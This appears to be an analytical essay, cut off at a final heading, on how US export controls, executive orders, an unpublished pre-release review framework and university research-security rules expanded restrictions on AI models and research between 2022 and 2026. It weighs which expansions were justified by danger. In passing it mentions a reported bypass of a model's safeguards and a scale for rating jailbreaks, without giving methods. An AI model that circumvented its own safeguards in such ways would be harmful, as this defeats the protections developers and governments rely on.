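# How safety and security justifications expand restrictions on AI research and publication, and what review limits them

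## What is being restricted, and when does growth in restrictions count as a ratchet?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without an export licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

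Restrictions on AI research and publication include laws, official orders and voluntary practices that limit who may read, use or build on AI work. The people who impose them usually give one of two reasons. A security justification is the claim that a restriction protects national security, including against misuse by foreign states or criminals. A catastrophic-risk claim is the claim that openness could contribute to harm on a very large scale. Either may be correct, but outsiders find it hard to check an official's judgment of danger, and a rule made for one danger may come to cover more material, more people and more years than that danger justified. AI models have also become more capable, however, and a rule that expands along with a real threat is working as intended. Telling which has happened in a given case requires details, starting with who can restrict what.

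### Seven instruments

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) surveys the US government's legal tools for shaping AI and ranks them by how likely officials are to use them for national security. Export control ranks near the top and blanket secrecy at the bottom.

Classification is the strictest instrument. A government agency marks information as secret, and a person who passes it to someone without clearance can face prosecution. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information relevant to producing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has reviewed it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Fischer and colleagues thought an AI version highly improbable, partly because many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional. Four years later, in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher, who want to restrict dangerous AI, cited the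 same Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. Since 1985, US policy has aimed to leave fundamental research (research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share) unrestricted unless an agency classifies it.

The penalties are clearest in export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which civilian and dual-use goods, software and technical knowledge need an export licence. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* also counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Letting a visiting foreign student read controlled source code in a Boston laboratory is one example. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected individuals. A criminal violation can bring up to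 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS's *Penalties* also lists the loss of the right to export and an administrative fine, set in January 2025 at $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can bind a single company without making a general rule by sending it an "is-informed letter", which is the form the June order took.

A patent secrecy order covers much less. The Patent and Trademark Office, acting with the defence agencies, forbids an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application. An inventor who discloses them anyway risks prosecution and loss of the patent. Fischer and colleagues expected such orders to matter little for AI, because AI researchers post their results online almost as soon as they have them.

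An agency that funds research can attach conditions to the money. It can reserve the right to refuse publication, forbid the researchers to share drafts with non-citizens, or keep non-citizens off the project. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists all three as examples. A researcher who breaks the terms can lose the grant. The conditions also affect export control, because BIS exempts fundamental research only where the researchers are free to publish. Until a funded project has satisfied its security conditions, its results do not qualify for the exemption, and sharing any that concern controlled technology is subject to the fines and prison terms of export law.

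Prepublication review means that authors submit a text to an authority before they publish it. The US government has run such schemes for cryptography and biotechnology. When review is voluntary, reviewers at a body such as the National Science Foundation or the National Security Agency (NSA) may recommend cuts, but authors can legally ignore them. For scientists employed by federal agencies, and for some who take federal money, review is a condition of their job or funding. Fischer and colleagues doubted that many AI researchers would volunteer for review unless the danger became much more immediate.

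Review of models before release is newer. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) has the NSA director use a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also directs officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing power and sets no penalty for staying out. But officials have other powers. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had worked on testing Fable 5 before its release and had approved it; the export letter came three days after the launch. *US lifts restrictions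 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

A developer can also withhold its own work, as Anthropic did when it kept an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking ability. No official takes part and the law attaches no penalty. But under the BIS rules, once a researcher or company decides to keep research results restricted or proprietary, the technology or software in them loses the exemption for fundamental research and can fall under export control. A developer's decision to withhold its work can therefore expand what the state may regulate without a new rule.

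### Papers, code, weights and access

These instruments bear on four different things, and the case for restriction is not the same for each.

A paper conveys ideas, and a reader still needs skill, data and computing power to turn them into a system. The danger of any one paper is therefore usually indirect, though nobody can recall it once it is out. Papers also have the strongest legal position. BIS considers unclassified technology published, and therefore outside its rules, if anyone may obtain it and pass it on freely. Mark and Scher expect that if the government ordered AI research classified, US courts would view the order as a prior restraint (a government order that stops speech before publication), which judges rarely allow.

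Code both explains something and does something, and the law has never settled which matters more. Export controls exempt encryption source code printed in a book but cover the same code in electronic form. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which is meant for machines. Mark and Scher read the leading appeal decision on code as speech, a 1990s encryption case that binds no court today, as denying protection to object code precisely because it instructs a machine and tells people nothing. Readability thus brings source code under the deemed-export rule, but it is also the best argument for treating that code as speech.

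The argument for restriction is strongest for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who holds them can run the model, modify it and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Weights probably also have weak legal protection. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech, likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

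A user with access to a running model sends requests and receives answers, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, block a request or close an account. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes layered safeguards of this kind, including storing customers' data for 30 days so that staff can study attempts to get round the safeguards. Because the developer can withdraw access, granting it by mistake is easier to correct than releasing weights by mistake, though the mistake may reach hundreds of millions of users first.

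It is also legally unsettled whether remote access to software counts as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said it does not, provided no technology or source code is transferred. The June letter relied on the opposite view. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this view novel and pointed to a bill in Congress that would grant BIS the power Commerce assumed it already had.

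### Five ways a restriction can grow

Scope expansion is growth in what a restriction covers or how long it lasts. It has five dimensions, and US export control includes an example of each.

- Items. In January 2025 BIS added advanced model weights to controls that already covered advanced chips, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, whose contents appear in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.
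- Persons. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- Activities. The same rule moved beyond the shipment of chips to their remote use, by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.
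- Purposes. The June letter relied in part on a provision against diversion to the military intelligence services of particular countries. Commerce used it to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or end use, which Mayer Brown's lawyers described as without precedent.
- Duration. BIS can suspend a company's export privileges for up to 180 days without hearing its side, renew the suspension for another 180, and renew it for up to a year where violations form a pattern. The June letter had no end date at all: it applied "until further notice", in the wording quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

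A single measure can expand along several of these dimensions while shrinking along another. None of the five examples is by itself evidence of abuse.

### When growth is a ratchet

A ratchet is an expansion in the scope of restrictions that officials leave in place after the danger that justified it has passed, or after it becomes clear that the danger was smaller than claimed and never warranted so broad a rule.

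The November 2026 rule clearly expanded restrictions, but it is not obvious whether the expansion was a ratchet. BIS (2026) justified it as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting American computing power in third countries. On that account, the danger had not changed, but the old rule had a loophole. Closing a loophole is not a ratchet, provided companies were using it, and figures on how much computing power Chinese firms rented abroad would largely settle the question.

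The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. This is a counterexample to the claim that controls only ever grow, but I would not rely on it heavily.

In May 2025, a new administration announced that it would not enforce its predecessor's rule. This looks more like a change of policy than a finding about the danger of model weights, so it is weak evidence that controls track danger.

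Better evidence would start by measuring what the restricted thing adds to what people can already get. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating "jailbreaks" (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards) does this. Anthropic says every model it tested, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the report behind the June letter. If so, the restriction went further than the danger justified from its first day, though it ended too soon to become a ratchet. But Anthropic was the restricted party, and Commerce published no evidence for checking the claim.

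A proportionate control also tightens after a measured rise in capability and applies to the models that show it. There is support for such a rise, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A control needs some other explanation if it tightens without such a measurement or covers models no more capable than those already on sale.

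The strongest evidence of whether a restriction is a ratchet comes after the restricted ability has become common. Officials who are responding to danger will then loosen the rule or raise its threshold. If they do nothing, a fixed threshold can widen the restriction without any further decision. The November rule applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to the companies it targets. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. As chips improve, fewer will be needed to reach the threshold, so the rule will cover smaller and more ordinary installations. Officials would have to measure whether the danger from such installations stays the same.

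Much of this evidence is secret, often for good reason, since an exact account of what a model can do to a bank's software would help an attacker. But outsiders cannot apply the test without that evidence. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so if more models pass the threshold next year, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the models improved or officials lowered the threshold. Even the existence of a patent secrecy order can be uncertain. Fischer and colleagues could say only that there was some chance of isolated use for AI. In June, Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Even with full declassification, years without an attack would not show that a restriction had worked, because there may have been nothing to prevent.

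People who cannot see the evidence often defer to an official's judgment of danger without independently testing it. This can be reasonable, because the official may have seen something that would persuade anyone, but the secret evidence may also be weaker than the public was led to expect. If no outsider has examined the evidence for an expansion, that alone does not make it a ratchet, but it cannot be counted as proportionate either.

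## How have US security controls on AI models grown since 2022?

The first of these controls covered hardware. On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. It acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on the grounds that China could use such chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. The rule did not apply to models or papers, although a laboratory that cannot buy chips will struggle to train a large model. By June 2026 the Commerce Department was claiming authority over who could query a finished model.

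### Public thresholds, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, dealt with models directly, but it only required reports and gave officials no power to stop a release. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry for national defence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the current administration, counts two principal sets of regulations on AI and cloud companies in Biden's order and calls both small compared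 with what followed.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months.

In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, BIS had used the same threshold in a stricter measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, also issued under the 2018 Act, would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Developers could have avoided this requirement by publishing their weights, so it mattered most to companies that kept them secret anyway.

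The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule. In a press release quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said the rule had "stifled American innovation". The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed it in November 2026, although the essay calls the May 2025 withdrawal a rescission. During those 18 months, a later official could in principle have revived the control on weights by deciding to enforce it.

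### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration that had dropped both measures changed its mind in the spring of 2026, which led to Executive Order 14409. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* traces the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

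Biden's order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. This is crude, since a very large model may be harmless and a small one may be good at hacking. The new order relies on a direct test of cyber capability, which should track the danger better. But anyone could check a model against the old threshold, while the new one is classified, according to the text in the Federal Register. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and a developer finds out whether its model is covered by asking the government. The order does not define a covered frontier model, an omission that the Congressional Research Service raised with Congress.

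The purpose of the controls also narrowed. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from safety, such as making models act in line with human values, to security, such as protection against cyberattacks. The 2026 order contains no equivalent of the catastrophic-risk claims behind much of the 2023 order.

Officials considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq, but settled on up to 30 days. The "trusted partners" who receive a model next may have it for some time before the public does. Developers and officials are to choose these partners together, which gave the government a say in who uses a new model first. Neither Biden's reporting duty nor the rule on weights did that.

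The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This clause, meant to reassure developers, only denies that the section itself creates a licensing power. The order's general provisions preserve every authority that agencies already have by law, and they give nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Commerce could therefore still demand a licence under export law, and it did so ten days later.

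### The letter to Anthropic

A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to the company's statement. According to Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter required an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. US citizens and lawful permanent residents could still use the models, and the requirement did not affect Anthropic's older models.

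Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Officials acted after another company (Amazon, according to CNN) reported a way around Fable's safeguards.

The order restricted only foreigners' access, but Americans lost theirs too because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. This led the company to plan nationality checks for all its users. While the order was in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect customers' citizenship and nationality, as Mondaq notes.

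The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a section of the export regulations that lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the second ground had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but they were less sure that a model is a controlled item at all. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick did not say what that was in this case. Commerce had tried to control weights in 2025, but it had never treated a whole model as controlled technology.

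It is also doubtful that a user who receives an answer has received the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. A Fable user never sees the weights, the code or the design. Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay rejects this argument because engineers can also work back from object code to source code, with difficulty, and the deemed-export rule exempts object code anyway. That seems right as a reading of the rule, but the comparison helps Anthropic less on security, since Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of distillation.

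BIS had already sent is-informed letters to Nvidia in 2025 about chips for China. Just Security explained that such letters usually concern dealings with particular foreign parties, and that officials often follow them with public rules. The breadth of this one was unprecedented. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) raised the same concern, calling the action an apparently significant new use of export control.

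Few people seem to have checked the decision before it was issued. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's findings had little influence. The article attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The decision could still be right, but this account weakens the usual reason for deferring to officials, which is that they have examined the evidence with help from experts.

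### How the letter ended, and what OpenAI did

Anthropic did not sue. Its technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and the restriction came off in two stages.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls still applied to everyone else (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), and Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that Commerce had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026), although the administration had disclaimed preclearance four weeks earlier.

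The withdrawal also came with promises from Anthropic. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick recorded that the company would look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models". These promises extend beyond the two models that had needed a licence to future ones, although a promise to cooperate is a much lighter burden than a ban.

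OpenAI had meanwhile shown the government its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned open access but changed course at the government's request. He added that he objected to "the government picking the customers", not to long safety tests. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

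OpenAI agreed to the delay of about two weeks at the government's request, and no public legal order required it. Two weeks earlier, the government had shut down a competitor's best models.

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework by 1 August. On 3 August, CBS News reported that it was finished (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed who had access to the text and which models it covered among the things outsiders did not know.

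A few facts became public through a lawsuit, which Allen (2026) describes for the nonprofit Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director gave the group an index of the records it was withholding. The index lists a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government withheld all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and claimed that it could not release even parts of them. No later release is known.

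The rules for reviewing the most capable AI models fill seven pages, and nobody outside government has publicly described reading them. Developers presumably know what officials have asked of them, but a university laboratory or a small company cannot tell whether the rules would apply to its work.

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, calls the result de facto licensing because, in his account, the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the company may release it to the public. He sees the June letter as an implicit threat to every other developer, and he cites the Pentagon's separate attempt to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk as a reason to doubt the administration's good faith. He also worries about favouritism, such as a president giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election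 and refusing the other. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The administration defends the framework as voluntary and as a balance between American leadership in AI and the danger to critical infrastructure. The order sets no penalty for refusing, which supports the claim that it is voluntary. It also calls for protecting the confidential information and intellectual property of developers who take part. According to Mondaq, the framework is voluntary on its face, but a company would be wary of refusing because that could bring national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

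The events of June only partly support the critics. Conner writes that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests, but according to Mondaq, Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable and worked with it to reduce the risks before the letter came. The letter looks more like a sudden decision that cooperation failed to prevent than a penalty for declining to take part. OpenAI's case fits the word "licensing" better, because the company wanted to release a model, waited, and released it once officials agreed. But that is one release, by a company that says it consented. The clearest evidence would come from a developer that declined to take part and released a covered model anyway, and no such case is public.

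The administration's secrecy about its reviews is harder to defend than the reviews themselves. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. She notes that export controls have for decades used public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computers, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. Publishing a hacking test would give attackers useful information, but it is much less clear what attackers would learn from a rule on who must submit a model, how long officials have to decide and what happens if officials object.

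### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI, which tests frontier models, was the one official source of measurements that might have helped outsiders judge these decisions. It used to publish some of its assessments, but the administration stopped it from doing so in June 2026, according to Transformer. Two people familiar with the centre told the publication that testing and research continued as before. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing research.

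The centre had been weak for some time. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, is now also the centre's acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year. Transformer puts the budget of its British counterpart at roughly six times that, and the Associated Press at roughly eight times. Even before June, testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service.

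Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials have also asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. Some think this could bring the centre more money and attention. Others fear that the White House will soften or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, sees a wider pattern in which the administration presents model safety as a security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy.

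Unlike the June letter, the halt restricts publication by the government's own scientists. It also has the weakest justification of any of the steps, because neither Transformer nor the Associated Press could report a reason for it. If frontier models became more dangerous in 2026, CAISI's results would be among the best evidence of that, so the administration is withholding measurements that might justify its controls.

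### The position in December 2026

The newest measure, a voluntary White House accord, leaves much of the checking to the companies. In September Trump asked AI developers for "tremendous self-policing" under it. Officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December and set deadlines, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models and announce a process for internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls and the first meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance are due by 31 January 2027. The accord does not limit what a company may publish or release. As of November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies comply.

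Officials sometimes argue against alarm. At the same meeting, they repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies relevant to cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

Anthropic's models are free of the June licence requirement, but Executive Order 14409 and its secret framework remain in place. In November, BIS also extended its chip controls to remote use from third countries. The government does not publish is-informed letters, so outsiders cannot rule out that another developer is subject to one. The public knows the wording of Anthropic's letter only because journalists obtained it.

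### The steps compared

The table sets out each step on the five dimensions of scope expansion.

| Step | Items | Persons | Activities | Purposes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, October 2022 | Advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Buyers in China | Shipment | Weapons, military planning, surveillance | No end date |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; lower for biology | US developers | Training and testing, by report only | Safety and security | Under 15 months |
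| Weights rule, January 2025 | Unpublished weights at or above 10²⁶ operations | Recipients abroad | Transfer of weights | National security | Never enforced |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Models above a classified threshold | Developers who take part | Government access, choice of first users | Cybersecurity | No end date |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Two named models | All foreign persons; in effect, everyone | Remote use of a model | Foreign military intelligence | 18 days |
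| Request to OpenAI, June 2026 | One named model | Everyone but vetted partners | Public release | Security, in general terms | About two weeks |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Advanced chips | Buyers in five more countries; Chinese firms renting abroad | Shipment and remote use | Closing a loophole | No end date |

The activities column shows the steadiest growth. Controls first covered shipping chips, then transferring model weights, and then using a model over the internet. The number of people affected jumped in June 2026 and fell back within weeks. The controls' purposes became narrower after 2023.

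Five of the seven steps concerned models rather than chips, and of those five only Executive Order 14409 is still in force. The draft's review period was also cut by two thirds before Trump signed the order. Controls on models have therefore not simply accumulated, with each new one adding to those before it.

Some of these reversals are better evidence than others that officials respond to danger. Both withdrawals in 2025 followed a change of president, and the new administration justified them by saying the measures hindered innovation, not by any finding about danger. The lifting in June 2026 is closer to a real correction, since the officials who imposed the control removed it after 18 days of technical talks. But Commerce did not publish what it had learned. It may have decided that the flaw was minor or that Anthropic had fixed it, or it may have accepted the company's promises. It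 also never gave up the legal theory behind the letter, so it could use it against another developer.

The administration that wrote Executive Order 14409 had repealed its predecessor's controls and campaigned against this kind of regulation. It reversed itself within two months of Anthropic's announcement that Mythos had unusual hacking abilities. That reversal is also harder to explain if officials were simply accumulating power. The simplest explanation is that the danger had grown, or that officials sincerely believed it had. This explains the order much better than it explains a letter that treated a Canadian lawyer and a Russian intelligence officer the same way.

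In 2023 and 2025, developers could read the threshold in a public document and check whether it applied to them. In 2026, officials classified the threshold, refused to release the framework and stopped CAISI's reports. They have not reversed any of these decisions so far.

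## How have security rules reached universities, conferences and published papers?

The 2026 controls on AI models did not apply to academic papers. What American university researchers may publish still depends mainly on a settlement from the 1980s, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to arm itself. Since 2019, Congress, the Pentagon and the funding agencies have added a second set of rules, which cover whom a paper's authors work with, who else pays them and what they have declared.

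### The settlement of 1982 to 1985

In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked the National Academy of Sciences whether scientific communication needed tighter control. A panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, answered in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), commonly called the Corson report.

The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring Western technology on a large scale and that a significant part of this had damaged American security. When it examined critical American losses, nobody could show it a documented case that came directly from open scientific communication. The panel was confident that more significant losses had come through other channels, such as legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade and resale through third countries.

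The panel noted that the lack of documented cases did not mean Soviet agents were not trying, and that open science had no doubt passed on a good deal of basic knowledge. It also distinguished published results from know-how, the practical steps that turn a principle into a working product. People acquire know-how by working for a long time beside someone who has it, and rarely from a paper. The panel was therefore more worried about a foreign visitor in a microelectronics laboratory than about a journal article. Universities cite the report in defence of openness, but it also contains an early argument for vetting people.

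The panel weighed these dangers against the benefits of openness. It argued that a country stays secure largely by staying ahead, and that the free circulation of transistor research in the early 1950s had helped give the United States its lead in electronics. It recommended leaving most university research unrestricted, with classification in rare cases and limited controls short of classification in a few others.

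President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, of 21 September 1985, dropped the last category for federally funded fundamental research. It made classification the means of control and required agencies to consider it before awarding a grant, so researchers would know before they began whether their work would be classified. *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (National Research Council, 2007) reprints the text.

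The directive protects only federally funded research, but companies now build most frontier models with their own money. It also permits any restriction that a statute provides for, so Congress can add conditions without repealing anything.

### Labels and contract clauses

In November 2001 the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that the directive remained in force. Within a few years, university officials were telling a National Research Council committee that agencies were limiting publication of unclassified work by labelling it "sensitive but unclassified", a category without a precise definition. Limits also came through subcontracts, when an agency gave a company a contract with publication limits suited to a company and the company passed them on to a university. In one aerospace project, the agency refused to remove the limits even though the main contractor kept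 asking.

The committee's report also covers wireless sensor networks, a lively academic field that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created in the 1990s by funding it. DARPA then moved to classify or otherwise restrict the technology, and the report describes a "deadening" of academic work on security uses. This is testimony from people who disliked the restrictions, and the committee did not measure the loss.

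In 2010 President Obama replaced the agencies' various labels with a single system, called controlled unclassified information. His order was meant to make markings consistent and did not mention research security. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) recounts that the system later became part of the guidance for two research-security measures, a presidential memorandum of January 2021 and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The system's purpose thus expanded, over more than a decade, to include research security.

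### Disclosure, and two opinions from JASON

JASON is an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, and its members can see classified evidence. In 2019 NSF asked JASON whether other countries, above all China, were exploiting the openness of American research.

JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) confirmed problems with undeclared commitments, conflicts of interest and one-sided collaborations, but called their scale and scope "poorly defined". According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON also concluded that some of what intelligence and law enforcement officials had interpreted as theft was ordinary sharing among colleagues, although there were "enough verified instances to warrant concern".

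The group proposed that researchers declare all their commitments and that institutions treat a failure to do so much like scientific misconduct. It advised against creating new kinds of controlled information to restrict areas of fundamental research. According to AIP, NSF responded in part by clarifying that grant applicants must disclose all current and pending support. Failure to disclose can bring penalties. In August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had not disclosed employees' Chinese affiliations on NASA and NSF projects, according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).

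By 2024 NSF had new duties under the CHIPS and Science Act, and it asked JASON how to identify sensitive research. JASON again endorsed the principles of Directive 189, but it revived the Corson panel's "gray area" of work that might need limits short of classification. JASON wanted NSF to judge individual projects rather than whole fields, and to flag a project only if releasing information could have a "significant, direct, and predictable impact on national security". It also warned that formal controls would raise costs and discourage some people from doing research in the United States.

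JASON changed its position slightly between 2019, when it advised against intermediate controls, and 2024, when it explained how to apply them narrowly. It attributed the new approach partly to the law, partly to academic research moving closer to commercial use, and partly to the Chinese government directing civilian science toward military needs.

### The Section 1286 list

The Pentagon has gone further than NSF by naming foreign institutions. Congress called for a list of them in Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, and the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, helped officials develop the first version. When the Pentagon published a list in June 2023, it encouraged universities to "exercise caution" with the institutions on it, according to Military Times' *DoD looks to block Chinese and Russian influence on US academia* (2023).

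Congress then barred the Pentagon, in the acts for fiscal 2025 and 2026, from awarding a university a grant or contract for the specific purpose of conducting fundamental research with a listed academic institution or its employees. A senior official can waive the ban case by case if that serves national security, lawyers explain in Mondaq (2026). Because the ban is set by statute, it does not conflict with Directive 189.

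The list has also grown. Kharon, a company that sells data on security risks, describes an early version made up mostly of institutions tied to China's defence industry and a few military academies. Later updates added dozens of service academies and defence laboratories. An update in June 2025 added civilian universities such as Chongqing University and Dalian University of Technology, both of which appear in UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025). The update of 23 July 2026 added more than 25 institutions, by the University of Illinois's count, and brought the total to 130 in China, Russia and Iran. The new names included Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shandong University, three of China's most prominent civilian universities.

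The Pentagon says it lists these institutions because they "have been confirmed" to engage in activities that make the misappropriation of American research more likely. *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, issued under the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War, gives each institution's name and country but no evidence about any of them.

Kharon reports that a laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong's school of materials science worked on hypersonic weapons while maintaining research ties with American universities, and that Fudan carries out chip research whose results pass to companies with military customers. If these reports are right, these additions reflect a danger that already existed or that grew as China drew its universities closer to its military. But Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce undersecretary, told Kharon that the government usually starts with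 "easily defensible targets" and then gradually broadens its restrictions to have more effect. On her account, the early lists were narrow for tactical reasons and could be expected to grow whatever the later evidence showed.

The Pentagon lists all of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, although the evidence concerns particular laboratories. Elsewhere it is more precise, listing only a centre for security and strategy at Tsinghua University and one defence laboratory at Shenzhen University. But at Fudan, the listing applies equally to a pure mathematician and a chip engineer. JASON had objected to this kind of rule, writing that projects within a single sub-field can carry very different risks.

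### The order to 30 universities

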